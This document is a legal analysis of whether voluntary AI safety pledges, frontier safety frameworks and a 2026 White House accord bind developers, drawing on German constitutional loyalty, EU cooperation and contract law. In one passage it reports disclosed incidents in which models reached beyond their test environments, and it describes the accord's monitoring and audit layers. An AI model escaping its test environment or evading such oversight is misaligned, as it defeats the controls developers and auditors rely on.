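# Can voluntary AI safety commitments bind developers without a statute or a contract?

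## What AI developers have promised, and what "binding" means

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, have publicly promised to test models before release, to let outsiders check their work and, in some cases, to hold back a model that proves too dangerous. Most of these promises appear in company policies or in declarations that companies signed at a government's invitation. Few rest on a contract or on a statute that obliges the company to keep them.

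Voluntary AI safety commitments matter a good deal in the United States. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the most recent pledge as a stopgap for federal legislation, which President Trump opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked. Whether such a pledge can bind a developer depends first on its wording.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

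On 21 July 2023 President Biden convened seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight commitments, all of which use the verb "commit". In the first, the companies promise "internal and external security testing" of their systems before release, done partly by independent experts. They also commit to protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), help outsiders report vulnerabilities, develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September.

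"Commit to" is a strong verb, and testing before release is a fairly concrete act. But the reporters O'Brien and Miller pointed out at the time that the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. On duration, a longer text that accompanied the fact sheet stated only that the companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

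### Seoul, and the companies' own frameworks

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments held an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI from China, as well as American firms. The signatories "undertake to develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems responsibly", in accordance with commitments that the document itself calls voluntary. Their most specific task was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, setting out the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. In the strongest sentence in any of the joint pledges, the organisations "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds,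 so how much that commitment restricts a company depends on the framework it writes for itself.

That second document is a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. It typically names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It also describes the tests that show whether a model has reached that threshold, and lists the security measures or release limits that then apply. Anthropic published the first well-known one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

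AI companies have worded their safety commitments differently. In the first version of its safety framework, Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. OpenAI wrote in its first version that only models with a risk score of "medium" or below, after safeguards, "can be deployed". Google DeepMind wrote that it aimed to implement its framework by early 2025. A reader can say with some confidence what would breach the first two commitments, but Google DeepMind's is harder to breach because it only states an aim.

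Frameworks are the most precise of the promises, and the ones developers control most. The developer drafts the policy, decides what its terms mean, runs most of the tests and can amend the text, as several have done.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence). According to Infosecurity Magazine, the signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump published the document, which has one page of text and one page of signatures, on his platform Truth Social. Four of the six companies had already made the July 2023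 commitments.

The longest run of the text in the press, in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), sets out four "layers of controls and audits" for each company:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
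2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The clause about hacking had a recent cause. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

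The six companies wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, whose team used to negotiate binding security agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, observed that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement, because nobody can show that statements using them are false. He found "will" only near the end, where the companies say that they will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Regular meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Some press accounts made the language sound firmer. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*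 uses "mandate" where the document says "should".

Martin reads the operative clause correctly but passes over the last sentence, where the signatories call the controls and audits critical "regardless of whether this is required of companies" and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Anyone who wanted to hold a signatory to the accord would start with that present-tense commitment, but "this" refers to controls that the signatories never defined. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports a complaint from Luiza Jarovsky, who works on AI governance, that the text doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose any way to measure them.

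The signatories also wrote, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." They therefore did not think they had just made law. The sentence is weaker evidence on whether they meant to bind themselves in some other way.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* gives the fullest list of what the document lacks. The document has no penalties, supervising agency or government certification. It also has no rules on who qualifies as an independent auditor, how the auditor should test, whether anyone must publish the results, or what a board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem.

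### What has happened under the accord since

Government officials met the signatories on 3 December 2026 and set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place, all by 31 December 2026. They "committed to having in place minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording is softer for the board committees, which each company "will aim" to convene by that date to review compliance with the accord. The White House list names SpaceX instead of xAI. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian report on the same statement, adds that the companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and stressed the need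 for standards for auditing internal controls.

The December dates make the accord easier to check. An outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but nobody could have checked compliance with "should implement" that way. The dates carry no penalty, though, and the wording comes from a White House summary of a meeting.

The government has also begun to look at existing law. On 4 October, Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), part of the force's job is to consider whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies to account. Separately, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, has opened an investigation into several leading developers over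 possibly unfair or deceptive practices. Neither the force's review nor the FTC's investigation enforces the accord itself.

### Four questions inside one word

People who argue about whether a pledge is "binding" are often arguing about different things. Four questions are worth keeping apart.

A source of obligation is the legal fact from which a duty arises: a statute, a contract, a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence) or, between states, a declaration made with the intention to be bound. A signature creates a duty only if the law attaches one to the act of signing. Signing a petition, for example, does not oblige the signer to do anything.

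A promise must be definite enough for a court to tell whether the promisor has kept it. If two companies sign a formal contract that leaves the price to be agreed later, many courts will refuse to enforce it because it gives them no price to apply. The accord's phrase "robust internal controls" has the same problem. The accord's scope is also unclear, because it refers to "every company" that trains and deploys frontier models, although only six signed.

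**Who may enforce it?** A developer may owe a duty to a customer, an injured stranger, the public through a regulator, or nobody who can go to court. The accord names no one who may enforce it. When asked about models that cause harm, Trump mentioned the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball noticed, not the FTC.

**What is the remedy?** A court might order the company to keep its promise, compensate anyone who suffered a loss, impose a fine, or merely declare that the company broke its word. The choice matters a great deal for a safety promise because once a dangerous model is in use, especially if people can download it, compensation comes late and an order to test the model even later.

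A promise can meet some of these four conditions but not others. In many legal systems, a person who owes a very old debt still owes it, but the creditor can no longer sue. The debt has a valid source and exact content but no remedy. The frontier frameworks often have exact content but a doubtful source. An *enforceable duty*, as the term is used here, meets all four conditions. An identified person or authority can have a court or regulator uphold it, with a remedy for breach.

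### Moral, political and legal obligation

A promise that fails all four of these legal questions can still create a *moral obligation*, which is what one party owes another as a matter of right and wrong. On most accounts a sincere promise does so, and a company that promises to test its model and then doesn't has wronged the people it addressed. The sanctions are blame and, if a corporation can have one, a bad conscience. Trump claimed this kind of obligation for the accord when he called it "morally binding".

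In this report, a *political obligation* is a commitment that people in public life hold one another to through criticism, loss of trust or the end of cooperation. (Philosophers also use the term for a citizen's duty to obey the state.) The standard international example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which thirty-five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, set down principles on borders and human rights. The signatories deliberately did not make it a treaty, but they accused one another of breaking it for years afterward.

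A *legal obligation* arises from a source that a legal system recognises. Usually, though not always, someone can enforce it in court.

*Soft law* means written norms that have no legal force of their own, although their makers expect compliance. International lawyers coined the term for declarations and guidelines between states, and others now also use it for industry codes of conduct. In that wider sense, all four kinds of AI promise are soft law. Classifying them this way does not settle whether they can bind developers, because soft law can acquire legal effects. A legislature can copy it into a statute, a possibility covered by the accord's line on codification. Two companies can write it into a contract, or a court can treat it as evidence of what a careful company does.

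### A test case

In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes a frontier safety framework containing the promise "we will not release a model above threshold X until an outside evaluator has tested it". It then signs the White House accord. Some months later, it releases a model above threshold X that no outside evaluator has tested. The promise does not appear in any customer contract or AI statute.

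The promise is about as definite as these promises get. It uses "will not", sets a threshold, and names an event that must come first. If nobody disputes that the model is above X, the hard questions are where the obligation comes from, who can enforce it, and what the remedy is.

The signature on the accord adds less than one might expect. The accord's third layer calls for an outside assessment of whether a company's controls work, but not for an outside test of each model before release. The 2023 commitments came much closer to calling for such a test. A developer could pass the audit and release this model untested without violating the accord's wording. If the signature matters, it is as evidence, for the public or a court, of how seriously the developer meant its own policy.

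Some of the legal arguments depend on whether anyone relied on the promise and whether the model has hurt anybody, both of which remain open questions.

Lawyers from different fields would disagree about whether the accord binds the developer. Some would say that good faith governs how people carry out existing duties but cannot create new ones, so without a contract or a statute the developer owes nothing that a court can enforce. Others, drawing on constitutional and international law, would say that a duty to cooperate, or a solemn public declaration, can bind by itself. Still others would place the accord among the conventions and courtesies of government, which officials treat as obligatory but courts leave to the political process.

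Consumer protection lawyers would ask whether the developer misled the public, and whether the FTC could act against it for doing so. Lawyers for private plaintiffs would ask whether anyone who relied on the promise, or whom the developer had undertaken to protect, could sue.

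## The view that good faith shapes existing duties but creates none

A lawyer who thinks that the developer in the test case owes nothing enforceable can still concede that it made a clear promise, perhaps a sincere one, and broke it. On this view, there is no legal relationship in which the breach counts. Good faith is what lawyers call an *accessory* principle, meaning that it governs how people behave within such a relationship but cannot create one.

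German constitutional lawyers have worked out this view in the most detail, in a setting that looks unfavourable to it. The German federation and its states have to deal with each other constantly, and the courts accept that they owe each other cooperation. If good faith creates no new duties there, it should be even less likely to create them between a company and strangers.

### Federal loyalty and its limit

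The German constitution, the Basic Law, divides powers between the federation and the states (*Länder*), but no article sets out a general duty of loyalty between them. Judges and scholars have supplied that duty, which they call federal loyalty (*Bundestreue*). The federation and the states owe it to each other, and the states also owe it among themselves.

The source of the duty is less clear. Bauer's *Die Bundestreue* (1992) lists the sources other scholars have proposed, including the nature of a federal state, Article 20(1) of the Basic Law (which makes Germany a federal state), customary law and the general principle of good faith. The Federal Constitutional Court has used several labels. Bauer rejects custom as a basis and treats loyalty as the form that good faith takes in a federation. If he is right, federal loyalty is a fair test of what good faith can do.

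Most scholars trace the modern doctrine to a 1916 essay by Rudolf Smend, who derived loyalty from the pact on which the German Empire rested. He wrote that each ally owed the others a kind of contractual loyalty, and should perform its constitutional duties and use its constitutional rights in that spirit. So even in this early version, loyalty concerned how the allies performed duties the constitution had already given them.

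The Constitutional Court stated this limit in 1961. The state of Hesse had complained that the federation was failing to redraw state boundaries, as Article 29 of the Basic Law then required. The judges accepted that the federation had this duty but found that it did not owe the duty to Hesse, and that Hesse could not rely on loyalty to make it so. They held that loyalty creates or limits rights and duties within an existing legal relationship between the federation and a state, but does not by itself create such a relationship. The court repeated this rule in 2001, when states objected to a federal halt on exploring the Gorleben salt dome as a possible nuclear waste store, and expressly called the principle accessory.

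The court's procedure has the same limit. Siegfried Broß, in *Überlegungen zum materiellen Verfassungsrechtsverhältnis im Sinne des Staatsorganisationsrechts*, explains that when the federation and a state sue each other, each can assert only what the constitution's rules on the organisation of the state give it, and neither acts as guardian of the constitution at large. Hesse could point to a real duty and a plausible breach, but it had no claim because the duty was owed to someone else. A citizen who finds that a developer has ignored its own safety policy may be in much the same position.

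### The Concordat judgment of 1957

The best-known illustration, which predates the formula, is the Reich Concordat, a treaty the German Reich signed with the Holy See in July 1933. Article 23 guaranteed that existing Catholic schools would remain and that new ones would open where enough parents asked for them. The Nazi government later abolished most Catholic schools. After the war, the treaty's obligations passed to the Federal Republic, which the Constitutional Court regarded as the same state as the Reich, but control of schools went to its constituent states.

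In September 1954 Lower Saxony passed a school law under which children of all denominations would normally learn together. Parents could apply for a Catholic school, but the application had to come from the legal representatives of at least 120 pupils, or of 240 where the local school authority covered more than 5,000 inhabitants. The Pope's envoy complained to the federal government, which complained to Lower Saxony. When their correspondence didn't settle the dispute, the federal government went to the Constitutional Court. Hesse and Bremen joined the case on Lower Saxony's side.

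The federation claimed a right of its own, rather than one belonging to the Holy See, to have the states respect the treaties that bind the federation. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 26 March 1957* (1957), the government first relied on loyalty in general and later on a specific duty to observe federal treaties. Another English version of the judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Reichskonkordat of 1933-decision* (1957), lists the government's complaints that the school law did not preserve the existing Catholic schools, made new ones too hard to obtain, gave the Church too little opportunity to check religious teaching, and did not guarantee the training of Catholic teachers.

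Lower Saxony replied that loyalty was too vague for a court to apply. The judges put that objection aside because the federation was by then asserting a specific duty, and whether the states had to observe federal treaties was a constitutional question the court could answer. The judges also accepted that a party may rely on an unwritten constitutional duty, so the federation did not lose merely because loyalty is unwritten.

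The judges then considered whether the states had a duty to follow the Concordat, which they treated as valid and still binding on Germany as a whole. Article 123(2) of the Basic Law keeps the Reich's treaties "in force", and the federation argued that this bound the states to them. The court read the article more narrowly, as preserving the domestic law that matched the treaties until the competent legislature changed it. On the federation's reading, a state could not have changed its own school law until the federal government had renegotiated or ended the treaty. That would have let the federal government determine state law on its own in a field where the federation had no power to legislate.

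The court decided the case on the allocation of powers. Under the Basic Law, the states alone legislate on schools, within limits set mainly by Article 7, which deals with religious instruction and private schools. The drafters had rejected motions to protect denominational state schools along the lines of the Concordat. In Article 141 they even released some states from teaching religion as a regular subject, although the Concordat required it. They also knew that several states had already departed from the treaty. The court reasoned that if the drafters had wanted to bind the states to the treaty's school clauses, they would have had to say so in the Basic Law.

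The judges then turned to loyalty, which they described in broad terms. A state whose laws have effects beyond its borders must consider the interests of the federation and the other states, and its legislature acts unconstitutionally if it obviously abuses its freedom. In foreign affairs the states must take loyalty "particularly seriously". The Federal Constitutional Court nevertheless held that loyalty did not oblige the states to observe the school clauses of the treaty with the Holy See, even though such a treaty seems to be just the kind of case the duty exists for. Article 7 already set out the limits on the states in this field and so excluded any further duty. If federal and state interests clashed, the two sides had to reach a workable balance by agreement, as equals.

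The court rejected the application without deciding whether the school law broke the Concordat, because even a clear breach would not have infringed any right of the federation.

The judgment supports the accessory view, though less directly than its reputation suggests. The federation lost because the constitution had settled the point against it and loyalty could not change that, not because it lacked a legal relationship with Lower Saxony. The two already had a very close one. The judges also declined to say how far the states must respect federal treaties in general. And the Reich, not Lower Saxony, had made the promise, whereas the developer in the test case made its own. The order of the judges' reasoning does carry over to the test case. They first asked what duties the constitution imposed and only then what loyalty could add to them.

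### The same rule between countries and between private parties

International law has a similar rule. In *Border and Transborder Armed Actions* (1988), the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between countries, held that good faith governs how states create and perform obligations but is not itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist. Nicaragua had sued Honduras over armed groups that it alleged were attacking it from Honduran territory. Honduras objected, among other things, that good faith required Nicaragua to wait until the Contadora process, a regional peace negotiation, had ended. The court rejected that objection because no other rule required Nicaragua to wait.

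A country can also bind itself by a unilateral declaration. In that case the declaration creates the obligation, and good faith explains why the country must stand by it.

In American private law, the duty that good faith shapes usually comes from a contract. Courts read an implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing into every contract, so neither party may destroy the other's expected benefit from the bargain, even by conduct that the text permits. *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service*, a 1995 decision of New York's highest court, shows what the covenant can require and where its limits lie. Brian Dalton, a high-school student, raised his score on a college entrance test by 410 points on his second attempt, and the testing company suspected that someone else had taken the test for him. His contract with the company allowed him to submit evidence in his defence. He did so, but the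 company focused on a comparison of handwriting and gave the rest of the evidence no real consideration.

The court held that the company had broken the contract. A right to submit evidence would be worthless if the company could ignore it, so the company had to consider the evidence in good faith. Dalton got only the good-faith review that the contract implied. The court did not require the company to investigate further on its own, since the contract promised no such investigation, or to release the score. A student who had read the company's public statements about fairness but never registered for the test would have had no implied covenant of good faith to rely on.

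Section 242 of the German Civil Code looks narrower. It requires a debtor to perform as good faith requires, with regard to customary practice. German courts have based a great deal of law on that sentence. In November 1923, after hyperinflation had destroyed the currency, the Reich's supreme civil court relied on it to hold that a borrower could not simply pay off an old mortgage in worthless paper marks. The decision changed what large numbers of debtors had to pay, but each of them already owed a debt.

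The prevailing view in Germany is that section 242 applies only if the parties have a special relationship (*Sonderverbindung*). The relationship is usually contractual, but it can also exist between people who have begun serious negotiations, or between neighbours, who may never have agreed on anything. Even between neighbours, the courts mostly use good faith to stop an owner from exercising property rights unreasonably. They let it support a claim of its own only in exceptional cases.

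### Why courts should respect the limit

The most obvious reason for this view is legal certainty. A company can find out which contracts it has signed and which statutes apply to it, but not so easily what "cooperation" on AI safety requires, because people acting in good faith would disagree. One developer might release a model's weights so that outside researchers can study them, while another keeps them secret so that criminals can't misuse them. If good faith alone created a duty to cooperate, both would learn only from a judge, after the release, which of them had broken the law. The Constitutional Court had a related worry in the Concordat case. It thought that binding the states to a treaty of doubtful validity would have been hard to reconcile with the rule of law, because their legislatures might have waited indefinitely to learn what they were free to enact.

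The argument from certainty is weaker when a promise is precise. The developer in the test case knows what it promised, but not whether a court will treat the promise as legally binding. It can fairly ask for a clear rule on that question.

Another reason is that creating a new duty may not be the court's decision to make. This was decisive in Germany, where a broad reading of loyalty would have moved control of schools from the states to the federation without a constitutional amendment. In the United States, the equivalent objection would be that a court had imposed a testing requirement that Congress has not enacted. That objection has some force, particularly if the court derived the requirement from a general ideal of cooperation, but it is weaker than it was in Germany. American judges developed much of the law of negligence without waiting for a legislature, and a court that holds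 one company to its own words does less than one that writes a testing regime for a whole industry.

Of the reasons for this view, consent applies best to voluntary pledges. The Constitutional Court described Article 7 as the most that the states could have been expected to accept when the Basic Law was drafted, and two-thirds of the state parliaments had to approve the document. Adding a duty later in the name of loyalty would have changed what the states had agreed to. The signatories of the White House accord likewise chose "should" when they could have written "must", and a court that used good faith to read "should" as "must" would be enforcing a term they had not agreed to.

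Defenders of the accessory view also argue that if judges could make a voluntary pledge binding in this way, company lawyers would advise against making pledges at all, and the public would lose information about how developers assess risk. That prediction may be wrong, because companies might have commercial reasons to keep publishing safety policies. It is also hard to see why the public should value a promise mainly because the company can ignore it. The argument from consent does not depend on the prediction, though, because a company can make a promise seriously without agreeing that strangers may sue over it.

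### Looking for a relationship in the test case

To use good faith against the developer, a claimant has to find an existing legal relationship that concerns the release of the untested model.

Members of the public who read the framework have no such relationship with the developer. They gave nothing in return for the promise, and the developer does not know who they are. Some may have relied on the promise, which could matter under promissory estoppel, but any duty would then come from their reliance and not from good faith.

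A paying customer is better placed, because the terms of service are usually a contract and American courts will imply the covenant into it. If the terms let the developer change models "at its discretion", the covenant might stop the developer from using that discretion to deprive customers of the service they paid for. It would not add a promise about outside testing from a separate policy document, and many standard terms include a clause making the written agreement the whole agreement. In the test case, the customer's relationship with the developer concerns access to a service, not the conditions for releasing a model.

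Rival developers that signed the accord might point to its promise of regular meetings. If that promise created a legal duty, which is doubtful, good faith would require each signatory to take part honestly. A rival could perhaps complain about a company that attended only to collect information and block every proposal, but it could not use the promise to stop a release. The companies' shared industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, may well have membership rules that bind its members under private law. Good faith would apply to those rules too, but it could affect testing only if one of them already covered testing.

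The government looks like the strongest candidate because the President signed the accord, but his signature did not turn a statement of what companies "should" do into an exchange of promises. An agreement separate from the accord and the framework would matter more. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to major new models before and after release. If such an agreement is a binding contract, good faith would govern how the company provides the access. An agency could also buy a model under an ordinary procurement contract that requires an outside test.

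The outside evaluator may also have a contract. If the developer hired a firm to test the model but released it before the firm could start, the firm might have a claim. It would probably recover its fee or lost profit. The people the test was meant to protect would get nothing from that lawsuit.

Even as an accessory principle, good faith can stop a developer from evading a promise. Suppose a hospital buys access to the developer's models under a contract that includes the testing promise. The developer hires an evaluator, gives it a weakened version of the model for one afternoon, and then releases the full version. It can argue that an outside evaluator has "tested" the model. A court applying the covenant of good faith would have good grounds to reject that argument, much as New York's judges would not let the testing company receive Dalton's evidence and ignore it. This protection would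 be useful because the drafters of safety promises can't foresee every evasion, but the hospital has it only because the promise is in its contract.

### How much the limit excludes

The main difficulty for the accessory view is that lawyers can often find a relationship when they want one. The German federation and its states, for example, are always in one. Bauer himself distinguishes a basic federal relationship, which creates a general duty of loyalty, from special relationships in which that duty has definite content. If the basic relationship were enough, a state could plead loyalty in any dispute with the federation, and requiring a relationship would exclude nothing.

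Some German material points that way. Bauer mentions a dispute between the Federal Post Office and a municipality over the use of Volkswagen vans on a "car-free" holiday island, which was decided on the basis of federal loyalty. *Verwaltungskompetenzen*, a law teaching case from Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, concerns a state's complaint about federal talks with the nuclear industry. The model solution treats the talks as measures within the federal relationship, although the federation had given the state no instruction.

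Once judges have found a relationship, they can also read many duties into it. In the court's formula, loyalty "constitutes" rights and duties as well as limiting them. Bauer's account of its effects includes duties to help, inform, consult and coordinate, many of which no constitutional text spells out. Willi Geiger, a judge who sat in the Concordat case, went much further and regarded loyalty as a central structural principle of the German state. Konrad Hesse, a constitutional scholar, wanted to confine it, partly because he feared that it would displace more specific constitutional rules. The claim that good faith creates no duties is therefore wrong if taken literally, because judges do derive new duties from it between parties whom the law has already connected.

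The Constitutional Court keeps the limit meaningful by requiring a legal relationship that covers the matter in dispute. Hesse had many legal dealings with the federation in 1961, but none entitled it to new state boundaries. Bauer also lists a concrete legal relationship as one condition for applying the loyalty principle. He considers loyalty an unsuitable basis for liability, so even a state that shows a breach should not expect compensation on that ground alone.

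With that refinement, the limit excludes more in the test case than it does in Germany. The German federation and its states cannot leave their shared constitution, so judges always have a framework in which to look for duties. A developer and a member of the public have no comparable framework, and any contract between them seldom covers the release of new models. Anyone who argues that the developer owed the public an outside test because it professed to act in good faith, or because it had joined a cooperative effort on safety, is using the principle in a way that courts in all these fields have rejected.

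This view rules out only good faith, standing alone, as a source of duty. Concluding that a developer has no duty because there is no contract or statute requires a further premise, that nothing else can create one. Tort law can, and so can some declarations. A claimant who can show that the developer's public promise was itself a binding act doesn't need good faith to create a duty.

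## The view that cooperation or a solemn declaration can bind by itself

Some constitutional and international lawyers think the accessory view is too narrow. Courts have held governments to unwritten duties because those governments belong to a common enterprise and must act as members of it. The International Court of Justice has also held a state to a promise it made to the world at large in speeches and press conferences, although nobody had accepted the promise or given anything in return. If either line of reasoning applies to companies, the developer in the test case may owe an outside test even though no contract or statute requires one.

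### The duties that loyalty adds

Willi Geiger, a Constitutional Court judge, held that loyalty creates concrete duties in addition to those in the text of the Basic Law. On his theory, even if no clause requires a state to consult its neighbours, it must do so if a loyal member of the federation would, and a court can enforce that duty.

Halberstam (2004), in *Of Power and Responsibility*, traces how the court based the doctrine on the abstract idea of a federal state, whose members must cooperate because of the nature of their alliance. The judges could instead have inferred a general duty from the Basic Law's several clauses about cooperation, which include a duty of mutual assistance between authorities and a system for sharing revenue among the states.

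In a 1952 case, a statute required the federal housing ministry to distribute subsidies "in agreement with" the states. The court inferred that every state had to consent, and that no state could withhold its consent arbitrarily. That could still pass as a reading of the statute, but the 1958 referendum case is harder to explain that way. Municipalities in Hesse wanted to ask their residents whether atomic weapons should be allowed on German soil. The towns had no power over defence, which was a federal subject, but the federation could not supervise towns. The court held that Hesse had to stop the votes, although no clause of the Basic Law required a state to restrain its towns for the federation's benefit.

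According to what Da Silva (2023) calls the "inherence claim", loyalty follows from federalism itself and so does not need to be written down. Da Silva finds scholars in several countries who make this claim, including Jean-François Gaudreault-DesBiens, who considers loyalty inherent in any federal regime although his own country, Canada, does not recognise the principle.

### The television dispute of 1961

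The best evidence for Geiger's theory comes from the Federal Constitutional Court's *First Television Case* (1961), which he helped to decide. The case concerned the federal government's plan for a second television channel. In January 1960 the heads of the state governments appointed a commission of two Christian Democrats and two Social Democrats to negotiate about broadcasting. The federal government, which the Christian Democrats led, never negotiated with the commission and instead talked to the state premiers from its own camp.

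On 8 July 1960 this group first discussed a television company that the federation and the states would own together. A week later it went through the company's articles of association. The Social Democratic premiers learned of the plan from a letter dated 16 July, which invited them to a meeting on 22 July. The state leaders made counter-proposals there. The next day the Chancellor replied that he would not postpone founding the company, and he founded it on 25 July. A federal minister held 11,000 of its 23,000 marks of capital on behalf of states that had not agreed to join and never did.

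The court found that the federation had taken over a function that belonged to the states and had violated the constitutional guarantee of free broadcasting. It also found a separate breach of loyalty, holding that the duty to act for the benefit of the federation extends to the "procedure and style" of negotiations. The federal government could not play the states off against each other by settling terms with some and leaving the rest to join, or treat state governments differently according to party. The court added that loyalty can create concrete duties beyond those the constitution expressly lays down, which is Geiger's position almost word for word.

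No text specified how the Chancellor had to conduct these talks, yet the way he conducted them broke the law. That is a difficulty for the claim that every duty needs its own clause. But the company would have been unconstitutional even if he had negotiated impeccably, so the finding on loyalty did not decide the outcome. The headnote also limits the duty to negotiations that become necessary under the constitution. The Basic Law had already made it necessary for the parties to negotiate, and the duty of loyalty governed how they did so. This fits the formula the same court adopted later in 1961, that loyalty does not create the underlying relationship.

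Suppose the developer in the test case had been negotiating a common testing standard with the other signatories of the White House accord, refused a short delay, and released its model two days later. A court that applied the Television judgment by analogy would condemn the hasty release. But it would be enforcing a duty to negotiate fairly, not a duty to have the model tested, and the developer had no obligation to enter those negotiations.

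An open-ended duty of loyalty has also been used against political critics. Halberstam distinguishes a "conservative" version of the duty, which promotes harmony among governments, from a "liberal" one, which protects political conflict between them. In 1932 the German Reich deposed the elected government of Prussia and argued in court that Prussia had been disloyal, partly because its interior minister had attacked the Reich's policies in speeches. The court found no breach of loyalty on the facts and upheld the takeover mostly on emergency powers. But it accepted that sharp public criticism by a state's ministers could violate the duty in times of extreme tension. A general duty to cooperate on AI safety might be used in the same way against a developer that criticises the industry's common position.

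### Sincere cooperation in the European Union

European Union law puts the duty of sincere cooperation in a treaty. Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires the Union and its member states to assist each other in carrying out treaty tasks. Member states must also avoid measures that could jeopardise the Union's objectives. According to Halberstam, the German delegation pressed for the original version of this clause in 1957. The Union needed the clause more than Germany did, because it had no general power to tax and relied on its members to administer most of its laws.

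Lawyers disagree about whether Article 4(3) creates obligations of its own or only strengthens obligations from other rules. Klamert's *The Principle of Loyalty in EU Law* (2014) distinguishes four functions of loyalty that help to explain the disagreement. Loyalty can be a general legal principle, a rule of interpretation, a supporting legal basis for a duty that also rests on something else, or a separate source of obligations. Klamert also sorts the duties by what they require, from considering the Union's interests, to coordinating with others, to abstaining from action altogether.

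Both camps can cite case law. In *Deutsche Grammophon* (1971), the European Court of Justice described the duty of cooperation as a general one whose content depends on the other provisions of the treaty. *Francovich* (1991) also fits the view that this duty plays a supporting role. Italy had failed to carry out a directive (a Union law that each state must put into effect) protecting the wages of workers whose employers went bankrupt. Unpaid workers sued, and the court held that a state may have to compensate people for such a failure, although the treaty did not provide for compensation. The court derived this remedy for breach of the directive from the system of the treaty as a whole and cited the duty of cooperation as a further basis.

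*Commission v Sweden* (C-246/07), decided in 2010, is the strongest example for the view that cooperation can bind by itself. The EU and its member states are parties to the Stockholm Convention, which restricts chemicals that persist in the environment. In July 2005 Sweden proposed on its own to add PFOS, a chemical used in products such as firefighting foam. The member states' common line in a working group had been not to propose PFOS yet, partly for economic reasons, but no formal EU act recorded this. The EU also shared power over environmental policy with its member states, so Sweden was in principle free to act.

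The court held that Sweden had violated the duty of cooperation by departing from a common strategy and splitting the Union's representation abroad. It also held that the duty applies whether or not the Union has exclusive power over the subject, and that a common position needs no particular form as long as someone can prove its content. Apart from Article 4(3), or its predecessor at the time, it is hard to see what rule Sweden would have broken. The judgment is therefore good evidence that cooperation can be a separate source of obligations in Union law.

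The ruling against Sweden is weaker evidence that cooperation can bind without any legal text, because Sweden had accepted the treaty clause when it joined. *EU Loyalty as Good Faith* (2015) argues that Union loyalty is a specific form of the international rule that treaties must be interpreted in good faith. If that is right, Sweden broke a treaty that the court had interpreted broadly.

Of the cooperation cases, this one looks most like the test case, because Sweden had the power to act and acted alone against a position the others had reached informally. If a clause like Article 4(3) bound AI developers, the minutes of a meeting might be enough to prove a common commitment to outside testing. But the clause does not address companies, and the White House accord contains no common position on testing each model before release.

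Sweden wanted worldwide restrictions on PFOS while the others preferred to wait, so the duty of cooperation held back the member state that wanted to move faster on safety. The same duty could stop a developer from adopting or announcing a stricter standard than its competitors. The court only declared the breach and ordered Sweden to pay costs, about a year after the parties to the convention had restricted PFOS.

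### Section 41 of the South African constitution

South Africa's 1996 constitution sets out the duty in more detail. Section 41 requires all spheres of government to cooperate "in mutual trust and good faith". They must inform and consult one another on matters of common interest, coordinate their actions, keep to agreed procedures and avoid suing each other. A public body in a dispute with another must make every reasonable effort to settle it, and must exhaust all other remedies before going to court. If a court is not satisfied that the body has done so, it may refer the dispute back to the parties under section 41(4).

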